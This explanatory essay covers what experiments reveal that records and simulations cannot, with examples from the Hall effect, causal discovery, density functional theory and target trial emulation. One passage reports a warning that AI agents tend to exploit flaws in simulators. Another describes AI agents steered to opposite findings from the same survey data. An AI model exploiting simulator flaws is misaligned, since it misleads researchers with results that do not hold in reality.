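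His answer about the Moon is a reasonable account of what causal claims mean, but it implies that experiments are not the only evidence for them. If a well-tested theory implies what moving the Moon would do, we can learn about some causes without intervening on them. The theory itself still needs support, and some of the support for the theory of gravity comes from experiments with lead weights in a closed room.

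### Effects that hardly exist outside the laboratory

Gravity acts everywhere, whether or not anyone isolates it, but Ian Hacking argues in *The creation of phenomena* (1983), a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening*, that scientists often create the phenomena that their theories then explain. The Hall effect is a good example. In 1879, the American physicist Edwin Hall sent a current along a strip of gold leaf between the poles of a magnet and found a small voltage across the strip, at right angles to both the current and the magnetic field. The field pushes the moving charges towards one edge, where they build up until their repulsion balances the push.

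In the simplest theory, the voltage is

V = IB / (nqt),

where I is the current, B the strength of the field, n the number of mobile charges per unit of volume, q the charge on each, and t the thickness of the strip. In a gold strip one millimetre thick, the Earth's magnetic field produces about five trillionths of a volt per ampere. Gold leaf is roughly 10,000 times thinner, and the field of a laboratory electromagnet can be 10,000 times stronger. Together, they make the voltage a hundred million times larger.

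Nobody in 1879 could have found the Hall effect by collecting readings from ordinary circuits. According to *Discovery of Hall effect*, a standard work of 1872 described a similar experiment as showing that the effect did not exist. Henry Rowland, Hall's professor, had looked for it without success, using almost the same arrangement that later worked.

A physicist today could predict the effect in gold from theory, but the electron was unknown in 1879. Even the formula above gives the same direction for every metal in which electrons carry the current, but Hall soon found that the voltage in iron has the opposite direction.

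Magnetic fields were deflecting currents in the upper atmosphere long before 1879, but Hacking's claim that Hall *created* the effect is more modest than it sounds. In a passage quoted in *Did Hacking Convert?*, he says he did not think of electrons as created, but did think of the photoelectric effect (in which light knocks electrons out of metal) as created "in a pure state". Even this modest claim limits what scientists can learn from records, because some of the most informative conditions are very rare unless someone sets them up.

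Aristotle's followers distrusted experiments because their conditions were artificial. *Experimentation and Instrumentation* explains that they believed anyone who wants to understand nature must not interfere with it. The Hall effect gives their view little support, because the same physics applies inside and outside the laboratory. Their worry is more serious in medicine and farming, where a treatment that works on carefully selected patients or plots may be less effective elsewhere.

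### Ten tests or two thousand

Suppose an engineer knows that a plastic turns brittle below some temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and wants to find that threshold to within a tenth of a degree. She tests a sample at 50 degrees. If it is brittle, the threshold is higher, so she tries 75; otherwise she tries 25. This method, called *bisection*, halves the range with each test. After ten tests the range is 100/1,024 degrees, or just under a tenth of a degree.

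Now suppose she has only records of samples that broke or bent at random temperatures. The threshold lies between the warmest brittle sample and the coldest flexible one. With n samples, the gap between those two temperatures is on average about 2/n of the full range. She therefore needs about 2,000 samples for an average gap of a tenth of a degree, and about 4,700 to be 95% sure that the gap is no wider than that. She would need 20 chosen tests or about two million random samples to locate a threshold to within a millionth of the range.

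Most of the saving comes from choosing each test after seeing the last result. If she had to fix all the temperatures in advance, the best she could do is space them evenly, which would take 999 tests. Bisection saves her time and money, but she learns nothing from it that she couldn't learn from the 2,000 random samples. If somebody else has already tested those samples, she can read off the threshold without running any tests.

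Choosing experiments well also helps when the unknown is a causal graph. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, work out how many experiments it takes to find all the arrows among N variables. In each experiment, a scientist randomises some variables, which removes every arrow into them, and observes the rest.

Suppose a scientist wants to know whether either of two variables, A and B, directly affects the other. If she randomises only A and the two stay related whatever else she holds fixed, then A directly affects B. If they don't stay related, either B directly affects A or neither directly affects the other. She can find out which by randomising only B, or by leaving both alone and checking whether they are related. If she randomises both, she can't learn whether either directly affects the other.

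With eight variables, there are 28 pairs to settle. If she can randomise only one variable at a time, seven experiments are enough, one for each variable except the last. In general, the number is N − 1. If she can randomise any number at once, she needs only four:

| Experiment | Variables she randomises |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | A, B, E, F |
| 3 | A, C, E, G |
| 4 | None |

For every pair of variables, at least one of the first three experiments randomises one and not the other. But all three randomise A, so if A does not affect B, they cannot show whether B affects A. The fourth experiment, which is plain observation, shows whether it does. In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments, rounded down, are enough for N variables. For 1,024 variables, that is 11 experiments instead of 1,023. If she can randomise at most two of the eight variables at once, she needs five experiments.

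Eberhardt and colleagues show that these numbers cannot be lowered in the worst case, in which every pair of variables has an arrow between them. They assume that there are no hidden common causes, no feedback loops and no selection bias. They also assume faithfulness, and that the scientist knows exactly which variables are independent, as if she had unlimited data. With hidden common causes, they only conjecture that N single-variable experiments, or 2 log₂(N) experiments on many variables at once, would be enough. Knowing part of the graph beforehand can reduce the number of experiments needed.

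### Questions that save computing time

Sometimes the records contain enough information, but extracting it takes too much computation. Imagine a machine with a button and a lamp that lights only when the number of presses is a multiple of three. The lamp is dark after one press and after two. An experimenter can find out whether the machine is in the same internal state both times by pressing once more. The lamp stays dark if the button had been pressed once before and lights up if it had been pressed twice, so the states differ.

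This machine is a simple *finite automaton*, a device with a limited number of internal states that changes state with each input. In 1987, the computer scientist Dana Angluin proved that a learner can efficiently work out any such automaton if it can try any sequence of inputs and can also propose a complete description of the machine, receiving a counterexample if the description is wrong. A learner using her method makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals for a machine with n states.

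Learning from random examples alone appears to be far harder. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that anyone with an efficient general method for doing this, even one only slightly better than guessing, could also break widely used ciphers such as RSA. Most computer scientists believe that no ordinary computer can break these ciphers efficiently. Unlike the limit set by the causal hierarchy theorem, this obstacle would disappear with unlimited computing time, because a learner that could search through every possible description would need only a moderate number of examples to find a good one.

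Angluin's learner needs counterexamples as well as the ability to choose inputs. A four-digit combination lock responds identically to 9,999 of its 10,000 codes, so no untried code is a better choice than any other. Bisection works so well because each test could easily go either way. In nature, no one supplies counterexamples, but a learner can instead check its description on random inputs and end up with one that is probably right about most inputs drawn the same way.

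### When choice helps less

**Noisy outcomes.** Suppose a doctor wants to find the dose at which half of patients respond. The chance of a response rises with the dose along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, from 12% at the lowest dose to 88% at the highest. To estimate that dose with a standard error of a thousandth of the dose range, she needs about 250,000 patients even if they all get doses close to it. If she assigns doses at random across the range, she needs about 330,000. Choosing the doses therefore reduces the number of patients she needs by about a quarter, whereas bisection reduced the number of tests the engineer needed by 99.5%.

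Each step in bisection has to wait for the previous result. If a test takes a growing season, ten steps take ten seasons. A farmer with 999 plots could instead test evenly spaced doses all at once and finish in one season. When each test is expensive, thousands of existing records may also be better value than a few new experiments, though autonomous laboratories could change that by making tests cheaper. Eberhardt and colleagues note that it is hard to say in general whether a few experiments on many variables are worth more than many experiments on a few variables.

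Hall first looked for a change in the resistance of a wire in a magnetic field and found none. More careful measurements of resistance would not have led him to the voltage across the strip. Yang, Yin and Wu (2026) similarly argue in *Discovery Foundation Models* that automation can make an AI system more efficient at pursuing a badly framed question without making it any better at noticing the problem.

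Choosing how to analyse existing data cannot replace choosing an experiment. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same American health survey. They told one agent to find a link between higher vitamin D and fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded, although they were restricted to defensible methods. Fa and Culjak argue that without experiments, further analysis typically adds plausible explanations instead of ruling them out.

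Their example is weaker than it looks, because the second agent's analysis was too imprecise to contradict the first's. The first agent estimated that people with an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D in their blood score 0.045 points lower for depression. On the same scale, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first estimate. Even if the agents had agreed, they would have agreed only about a correlation.

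## What can a simulation reveal that was not put into it?

In a simulation, a scientist can run any experiment, even one that doubles the Earth's mass. But she is changing only a model, and a theorem from information theory seems to show that she cannot learn anything new about the world this way.

### The argument that simulation adds nothing

*Mutual information*, written I(X; W), measures in bits how much X reduces our uncertainty about W. Suppose W is whether a patient has an infection, with even odds, and X is the result of a test that is right 90% of the time. The doctor starts out one bit short of certainty. The result leaves her 0.47 bits short on average, so it carries 0.53 bits about the infection. She then feeds it into a program that simulates the disease and prints a forecast, Y. The *data processing inequality*, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues discuss in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*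 (2026), states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

The program's forecast carries at most 0.53 bits about whether this patient is infected, however elaborate the program is. The program has access to the test result but not to the patient, so the forecast adds nothing about the infection for anyone who already knows the result. The result and the forecast together therefore carry exactly as much information about the infection as the result alone, and the forecast by itself cannot carry more than the two together. Random numbers inside the program don't help, because they are unrelated to the patient. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a version that measures information by the length of computer programs instead of by probabilities. In that version, deterministic processing cannot increase the information that one object carries about another by more than a constant.

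In science, W is some fact about nature and X is everything the scientist already has, including her theories. Before Cavendish's experiment, for example, astronomers could not have learned the Earth's mass from a million simulated orbits of the Moon, because the real orbits behind the simulations did not determine it.

### Why compute, then?

In *Two Puzzles About Computation*, the computer scientist Samson Abramsky (2014) asks why people compute, and answers that they want information they did not have before. He recalls an eminent physicist objecting that Shannon's theory of information implies computing cannot produce new information.

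The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. Because the number determines its prime factors, someone who works them out gains no information by Shannon's measure. Yet most people will learn something from being told what the factors are. Shannon's measure assumes a reasoner who sees every consequence of what she knows immediately and without effort.

Simon (1996) argued in *The Sciences of the Artificial* that a simulation can reveal something new, even though it is no better than its assumptions and a computer does only what its program tells it to do. The implications of correct premises may be very hard to work out. In his weather example, physicists know the equations for a small parcel of air, but they need a computer to calculate what happens when vast numbers of parcels interact.

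Newer work replaces Shannon's ideal reasoner with a limited one. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes *predictive V-information*, which counts only the information that a given class of predictors can use. Processing can increase this usable information. For example, a decoded message contains more of it than the coded one for a reader who could not break the code.

Finzi and colleagues tested a related idea on *cellular automata*, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps from random starts on rows of 64 cells, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output was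 effectively random to them. On rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, because its output contains complicated but learnable regularities. All three rules are equally short, and a reasoner with unlimited computing power could have deduced the output of any of them.

AlphaZero, a computer program, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. It is a good example of discovery by computation, but it is a special case because the rules it was given define chess completely. A program that simulates a chemical reaction has only somebody's model of the reaction, which may be wrong. A chemist can use computation to find out what her theory implies, and the result may greatly surprise her, but she can't find out whether the theory is true by computation alone.

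### Eighteen petabytes for fifty particles

Chemistry should suit this kind of discovery because physicists know the equation that governs electrons in ordinary molecules, but the equation is hard to solve. For example, 50 particles that can each be in one of two states have 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 1.1 million billion. A full quantum description assigns each combination an *amplitude*, a complex number that determines its probability. At 16 bytes per amplitude, storing them takes 18 petabytes, and each additional particle doubles that. With 300 particles, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

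Physicists can sometimes store much less, because many states have a structure that allows compression. But chemists still use approximations, because in general the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons, as Luise, Huang and colleagues note in the Microsoft paper *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (2025).

Their most common method is *density functional theory*. An exact description of benzene's 42 electrons depends on all their positions, which takes 126 coordinates. Density functional theory instead uses the electron density, the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates. In principle, the exact energy can be calculated from the density. But nobody knows the exact form of the *exchange-correlation functional*, the part of the formula that covers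 the subtler quantum effects of electrons on one another, so chemists choose from hundreds of approximations to it.

They usually aim for errors below 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), because small errors in energy have large effects. The balance between the products and the starting materials of a reaction depends on the equilibrium constant,

K = exp(−ΔG / RT),

where ΔG is the difference in free energy between them, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 25 °C, RT is 0.593 kcal/mol, so an error of 1 kcal/mol changes K by a factor of exp(1/0.593), or about 5.4. If the true mixture is half product, the chemist will predict 84% or 16%.

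Luise and colleagues trained a neural network called Skala to serve as the functional, and compared it with standard functionals on 55 sets of test problems. The table gives average errors in kcal/mol for some of these sets. B3LYP is a popular functional from the 1990s, and ωB97M-V was the most accurate conventional functional they compared.

| Problem | B3LYP | ωB97M-V | Skala |
|---|---|---|---|
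| Weak attraction between two molecules | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Breaking a molecule into atoms | 3.21 | 2.08 | 1.50 |
| Energy barriers of reactions | 5.10 | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Comparing forms of the 60-atom carbon cage | 2.40 | 11.85 | 8.16 |
| Problems in which electrons wrongly repel themselves | 18.05 | 10.75 | 12.68 |
| Weighted average over all 55 sets | 6.38 | 3.23 | 2.80 |

Reaction rates also depend exponentially on barriers. At room temperature, a barrier error of 1.33 kcal/mol changes the predicted rate about ninefold, and an error of 5.10 kcal/mol changes it more than 5,000-fold. The ranking of the functionals also changes from row to row. The old functional is clearly more accurate than the other two on the carbon cages, so a chemist with a new kind of molecule can't simply pick the functional with the lowest average error.

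The correct answers in such tests come mostly from slower and more accurate calculations. The calculations that Luise and colleagues used for training match experiments to within about 1 kcal/mol, so a chemist with enough computing power can skip the measurement for many small molecules.

Metal surfaces are harder to simulate accurately. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, cite evidence that the choice of functional can make the predicted rate of ammonia synthesis uncertain by a factor of up to 100. Standard functionals also place carbon monoxide in the hollows between the atoms of a platinum surface, whereas experiments at low coverage find it on top of an atom. Abdallah and colleagues trained a functional that predicts the correct position, even when they left all data on solid platinum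 and its surfaces out of the training set. They trained it largely on more computationally demanding calculations, which also predict the correct position. A chemist with more computing power could therefore have corrected this mistake without an experiment, although experiments exposed it.

### Can a copy be better than the original?

Density functional theory is still too slow to follow many thousands of atoms over time. Researchers therefore run it on many small arrangements of atoms and use the results to train a *machine-learned potential*, a model that predicts the energy of new arrangements far faster.

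Developers usually report how closely a potential matches the theory used to train it. *DPA4* (2026), for example, reports an average error of 9.4 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom on a large set of inorganic materials. *Position* (2026) points out that the accuracy target of 1 kcal/mol, about 43 meV, applies to energy differences between whole structures. Errors of 9.4 meV on each of ten atoms would exceed that target if they all had the same sign, because they would add up to 94 meV. This matters when researchers use such potentials to predict which new crystals are stable.

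A potential can also agree with the theory it was trained on and still disagree with nature. Kellner, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Errors that matter*, compared several potentials with measurements. PBE, a widely used functional, had a typical error of 0.18 electronvolts per atom in the energy needed to break molecules apart. A potential trained on PBE calculations had an error of 0.37, so it added errors of its own. For the spacing of atoms in solids, the potential had the same error as PBE, 0.08 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that the functional ωB97M-V makes some attractions between molecules too strong, and so does a potential trained on it.

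More training data may not help much if they come from the same theory. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) tested potentials on about 1,500 minerals with known properties. Two potentials with especially large training sets completed every simulation, but their predicted densities were off by 5.3% and 6.9% on average, more than the 2–3% that is acceptable in practical work.

All this fits the data processing argument. However, in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?*, Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a potential that is more accurate than every method it was trained on. They trained it on calculations of how the ammonia molecule turns inside out, like an umbrella in the wind. The calculations used four methods of increasing accuracy, in a coarser and a finer version. The most accurate of these calculations had an average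 error of 0.085 kcal/mol, compared with 0.017 kcal/mol for the new potential.

It works because quantum chemists know how the error shrinks as a calculation gets finer. Suppose the coarse version gives an energy of 10.8 and the fine one 10.3. If a standard rule implies that the fine version's error is 27/64 of the coarse version's, the exact value must be about 9.9, lower than both. Dral and colleagues applied rules of this kind to their model's predictions. They measured the model's errors against a still finer calculation, but the extrapolated predictions also agree better with experiment. This motion produces a small energy gap, measured at 0.793 in the usual units. Their potential gave 0.754, while the same model set to copy its most accurate training method gave 0.669.

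This shows that, contrary to common belief, a model can be more accurate than its training data if it uses knowledge of how the data are wrong to correct them. It does not violate the data processing inequality, because the extrapolation rule was part of what the chemists already knew.

### A thousand times better, ten doublings longer

Simon's example of the weather faces a limit that a faster computer would not remove. In a *chaotic* system, small errors in the starting state grow exponentially. If they double in every period T, a forecast remains useful for a time

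t = T × log₂(E / e),

where e is the error at the start and E is the largest error we can tolerate. Measuring the start a thousand times better divides e by 1,000 and adds log₂(1,000), or about ten, doubling times. If errors doubled every two days, replacing every weather instrument with one a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by 20 days. Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist who did much to found the study of chaos, argued in 1969 that the atmosphere could be worse than this. Errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement would gain less time than the one before.

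Finzi and colleagues point out that a limited observer cannot predict the exact state of a chaotic system far ahead, but can learn how often each kind of state occurs. One example is the sequence produced by starting with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubling it and dropping any whole part. Someone who knows only the first 20 binary digits of the starting number will know nothing about where the sequence is after 20 steps. But for almost every starting number, the sequence spends half its time below 0.5. This is why a climate model can estimate the average rainfall of a future decade without predicting the rain on any day in it.

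Forecasters deal with chaos by measuring the atmosphere again every few hours. These measurements are observations, so chaos alone is a reason to keep collecting data but not to run experiments.

### What the model leaves out

If Cavendish could have simulated his apparatus, he would probably have included the lead weights, the arm and the stiffness of the wire, but not the draughts that kept the real arm creeping.

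Kellner and colleagues ran into omissions of this kind. Their potentials ignore any atom more than 4.5 ångströms away, so the noble gases, which solidify when cold enough, never do so in the simulation. Three of the potentials also lacked a weak long-range attraction between atoms, and simulations of liquid arsenic using those three failed. The researchers knew what was missing because they knew how noble gases and arsenic behave. With an unfamiliar material, they could have mistaken the result for a discovery.

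Most of the details a simulation leaves out do no harm. Simon observed that scientists usually want to predict only a few properties of a system, and that they need to model only the parts that affect those properties. Chemists learned a great deal about how substances react before anyone knew about molecules. An engineer can predict a satellite's path without knowing what is inside it. But it is hard to know which details can be left out. In fields such as cell biology, where many mechanisms are still unknown, researchers often have to learn a model from experimental data instead.

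A partial remedy is to use several models and treat their disagreement as a warning. Kellner and colleagues combined potentials trained on five versions of density functional theory, and used measurements on molecules and solids to decide how much weight to give each and how far to trust them. For liquids not used in this step, the potentials generally disagreed more where their predictions were worse. The method still needed measurements at the start, and it can't reveal a mechanism that all five versions leave out.

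Searching a simulation for the best design makes the simulation's errors more harmful. Suppose 1,000 catalysts are equally good and the simulation's errors follow a bell curve. The catalyst that looks best will on average appear 3.2 standard deviations better than it is, purely because its error was the most favourable. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding solutions that exploit flaws in a simulator. They recommend using simulations to filter candidates before physical tests, not to replace them.

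### Is a simulation a kind of experiment?

Scientists who run simulations often call them "experiments". They change one input, hold the others fixed and look at what happens. Philosophers disagree about whether simulations count as experiments.

Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics, argued in 2005 that it is easier to draw conclusions about the world from a laboratory experiment than from a model, because the experiment usually uses the same kind of material as the part of the world it is about. She added that a model can surprise a scientist, but only an experiment can *confound* her by producing something her theory cannot explain.

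Wendy Parker replied in 2009 that a simulation study is literally an experiment, but the thing being experimented on is a computer. She also argued that the system experimented on should be similar to the system it represents in the respects relevant to the question, but need not be made of the same material. For predicting tomorrow's weather, a good computer model may resemble the atmosphere more closely in those respects than a tank of real air and water does.

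According to Eric Winsberg, the difference between experiment and simulation lies in how researchers justify their conclusions. Frigg quotes his 2001 claim that simulation studies have features new to the philosophy of science. Winsberg later argued that experimenters and simulators both have to show that what they studied can stand in for what they care about. He argued that simulators do this by appealing to what they know about building good models of their target.

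If Parker is right, a system that can only run simulations does perform experiments on computers, but we can learn about maize from them only if the program resembles maize. So her account doesn't get around the data processing inequality. Her point about similarity is persuasive, and it applies to laboratories too, since a drug trial in mice uses living tissue and can still mislead doctors about people. But Morgan's point about being confounded still holds. When a researcher experiments on the thing she wants to understand, her results reflect all its mechanisms, including those she has never heard of, whereas a programmer can include a mechanism only if she knows about it or at least has data that reflect it.

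### Does Gödel's theorem prove that science needs experiments?

Duraisamy (2025) claims in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that Gödel's incompleteness theorems and computational irreducibility "guarantee that no purely computational system can discover all truths about nature", and concludes that discovery requires empirical feedback.

*Computational irreducibility* is Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome nobody can work out faster than by going through every step. Rule 30 is thought to be an example, though nobody has proved it. A computer can still find the outcome of an irreducible process by computing every step, just as anyone who knows Rule 30 and its first row can find the millionth row by computing all the rows in between. This is slow, and an experiment can be more practical because the physical process goes through the steps anyway. Duraisamy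 himself recommends that AI systems probe reality through "experiments and simulations", although a simulation is subject to every limit on computation.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a computer, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from it. The statement might be that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions. Experiments cannot establish this either, because nobody can check infinitely many numbers.

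Similar results exist in physics. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no algorithm can determine, for every idealised material of infinite size, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy and the next. For any finite sample, however, a long enough computation would give the answer.

Duraisamy is probably right that discovery needs empirical feedback. His example of Michael Faraday, who found electromagnetic induction by experiment before Maxwell's equations existed, supports this better than Gödel's theorem does. Discovery would need that feedback even if every theory were complete. Alfred Tarski showed that elementary Euclidean geometry, unlike arithmetic, has axioms that prove or disprove every statement in its language, and that a computer can work out which statements are true. But no such computation can show whether real space satisfies those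 axioms. Measurements of starlight passing close to the Sun indicate that it does not satisfy them exactly.

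## How often do observational studies of treatments agree with trials?

Adjusting for confounders gives the right answer if researchers recorded the right ones, but they cannot tell from the records whether they did. Medicine offers the most direct check, because many drugs have both observational estimates, from patient records, and results from *randomised trials*, experiments that assign treatments by chance so that the groups differ systematically only in the treatment. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, one of them is biased or they measure different things.

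### The hormones that seemed to protect the heart

Many women take oestrogen to relieve the symptoms of menopause, often with a progestin, a hormone that protects the womb. In the 1980s and 1990s, cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, suggested that these hormones also prevented heart disease. *Advances in hormone replacement therapy* reports that more than 40 observational studies together put the risk 40–50% lower among users. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* (Suissa, 2012) gives pooled estimates from 1998 of a 30–34% lower risk.

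The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to combined hormones or a placebo. Its organisers stopped this part of the trial early, in 2002, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The *hazard ratio* for heart disease was 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.63. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups among people who have not yet had one, so women on hormones developed heart disease at a 29% higher rate. That was about seven extra cases a year per 10,000 women.

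Confounding was an obvious possible explanation, because women who chose hormones tended to be richer and healthier. But the older studies also compared women who were already taking hormones with women who weren't, and that alone can make a harmful treatment look beneficial. Suppose 1,000 of every 10,000 women have fragile arteries and a 10% chance of a heart attack each year, while the rest have none. Hormones raise the chance to 30% in the first year and then have no effect. In the first year, 300 women on hormones have heart attacks, compared with 100 of the others. Among women who have not yet had one, the second-year risk is 70 in 9,700 on hormones and 90 in 9,900 off them. A researcher who started in the second year would find a 21% lower risk on hormones, because more of the fragile women taking them had already had heart attacks and were left out of the comparison.

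Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the cohorts that had suggested a benefit. They treated its records as a series of trials. In each, they compared women who had just started hormones with similar women who had not, and kept every woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped hormones. The hazard ratio was 1.42 (0.92 to 2.20) over the first two years and 0.96 (0.78 to 1.18) over the whole follow-up.

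Risk also varied with time since menopause. In the reanalysis, the hazard ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. In the Women's Health Initiative, the corresponding ratios were 0.89 within ten years, 1.22 after 10–19 years and 1.71 after 20 or more. *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk* notes that most women in the trial had started hormones long after menopause. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the disagreement. In *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, Prentice (2008) also reports that the trial and cohort data agree on an early rise in heart disease.

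The reanalysis is not conclusive, because its confidence intervals all include no effect and Hernán and colleagues knew the trial's result when they designed it. With a better design, researchers could have found a warning in the same records, but nobody can say whether they would have chosen that design in 1998.

### Writing the protocol first

This approach grew into *target trial emulation*, which Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out as a general framework in 2016. Researchers describe the randomised trial they would like to run, then copy its protocol as closely as the records allow. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target trial emulation in oncology*, list the parts of such a protocol. For hormone therapy, the steps might be:

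1. Decide who could join, such as women past menopause with no heart disease and no recent hormone use.
2. Define the treatments: start combined hormones now, or don't.
3. Find a substitute for random assignment. A common one is to pair each woman who started with a woman who didn't but who had nearly the same *propensity score*, the chance of starting predicted from her recorded age, illnesses and other characteristics.
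4. Start the clock at *time zero*, when a woman both qualifies for the study and enters one of the treatment groups.
5. Define the outcome, the length of follow-up, and what to do about women who stop or switch.
6. Fix the statistical analysis, then run it on the records.

Getting the fourth step wrong can make a useless drug appear to save lives. Suppose 20 of 100 patients die within three months of diagnosis, before anyone starts the drug. Half of the 80 survivors then start it, and ten patients in each half die by the end of the year. If we count from diagnosis, 10 of the 40 treated patients died (25%), compared with 30 of the 60 untreated patients (50%). Epidemiologists call this *immortal time bias*, because nobody in the treated group could have died during the first three months. Counting from three months for everyone gives the correct answer, 25% in both groups.

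A study described as a target trial emulation can still be at risk of immortal time bias. Huang and colleagues examined 54 emulations of cancer treatments and judged that 30 were.

### Thirty-two trials and 106 pairs

The most prominent test is RCT-DUPLICATE, in which researchers emulated 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. For each trial, the team registered a protocol and then matched patients on more than 100 characteristics before comparing outcomes between the treatments. The table gives five of the results as hazard ratios.

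| Trial | Treatments compared | Trial result | Claims data before matching | Claims data after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Liraglutide or placebo, for diabetes | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Zoledronic acid or placebo, for osteoporosis | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| ONTARGET | Telmisartan or ramipril, for high cardiovascular risk | 1.01 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Sacubitril–valsartan or enalapril, for heart failure | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.02 |
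| IMPACT | Three-drug or two-drug inhaler, for chronic lung disease | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

Matching removed most of the error for LEADER but moved the estimate for PARADIGM-HF further from the trial's. For IMPACT, the trial showed a benefit but the emulation suggested harm, and neither confidence interval included 1.

In May 2026, Wang, Tang and colleagues published a broader review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, in the medical journal *The BMJ*. They collected 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies, including pairs from RCT-DUPLICATE, and separately analysed the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial's design most closely.

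| Measure | RCT-DUPLICATE | All 106 pairs | Closest 62 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two sets of results | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Difference within the range of chance | 75% | 79% | 87% |
| Emulation's estimate inside the trial's confidence interval | 66% | 69% | 79% |
| Full agreement on statistical significance | 56% | 50% | 58% |

The *correlation* is 1 if the results of the emulations and the trials lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. It does not measure constant bias. Because it is calculated from the logarithms of the hazard ratios, it would still be 1 if every emulation gave exactly half the trial's hazard ratio. It can also depend heavily on a few trials with unusually large or small effects. When Wang and Schneeweiss removed one or two possible outliers from their 32 pairs, the correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.86.

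To judge whether a difference is within the range of chance, researchers calculate

z = (log HR₁ − log HR₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²),

where HR₁ and HR₂ are the hazard ratios from the trial and the emulation, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard errors. They count the pair as agreeing if z is between −1.96 and 1.96. If both studies measured the same effect without bias, 95% of pairs would pass, so 79% means that there is real disagreement in some of them. The test is also easy to pass with imprecise data. For a trial of the kidney drug dapagliflozin, the emulation passed with an interval of 0.52 to 1.26, which is compatible with halving the risk or raising it by a quarter.

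The next row has a lower benchmark, since two equally precise, unbiased studies of the same effect would meet its test about 83% of the time. The 79% for the closest emulations is therefore not far from what we would expect of a second trial. *Full agreement on significance* means that both confidence intervals lie entirely on the same side of no effect. Unbiased studies often fail this test because one is smaller than the other.

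Wang, Tang and colleagues also calculated the *ratio of ratios*, which is the emulation's result divided by the trial's. The average was 0.97 (0.92 to 1.03), so emulations overall were not clearly biased in either direction. But errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the average doesn't show how accurate the emulation for any one drug is. The ratio was 0.82 for ONTARGET, where the claims data suggested a benefit that the trial did not find, and 1.28 for PARADIGM-HF, where the trial found a benefit that the claims data did not show. The average of those two on a logarithmic scale is 1.02, which looks like almost perfect agreement. Among all 106 pairs, only 59% of the emulations came within 20% of the trial's estimate. In 18 pairs, the ratio was below 0.70 or above 1.43.

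### Which emulations fail?

Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, looked for what the failures in RCT-DUPLICATE had in common. In the 29 pairs they analysed, three features of the trials accounted for nearly all the disagreement beyond chance:

- Treatment began in hospital. Insurance claims don't record drugs given there, so the emulations covered only patients who survived to collect a prescription after discharge.
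- Patients had to stop an existing treatment when they joined, as in IMPACT. Stopping can itself make patients worse, so these trials partly measured the effect of withdrawal.
- The drug took a long time to work. In ordinary care, patients often stop taking a drug before then.

These differences suggest that many emulations failed because they measured a different effect from the trial, rather than because of hidden confounders. However, Heyard and colleagues chose the three features from 1,024 possible combinations using only 29 pairs, so part of the fit may be luck. In the BMJ review, delayed effects were again associated with worse agreement, but stopping an existing treatment made no difference. The reviewers' final model explained only about 10% of the variation in agreement.

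Emulations can also differ from trials because their patients differ. Two emulations in the review used the records of American military veterans, 98.8% of whom were men, while the trials they copied were 66% men. Both emulations' results differed from the trials' by more than chance would likely explain. Emulations that used only insurance claims had an average ratio of ratios of 0.89. The reviewers describe this as underestimating treatment effects, but by their own definition a ratio below 1 means fewer bad outcomes in the emulation, which usually makes a treatment look better than it did in the trial.

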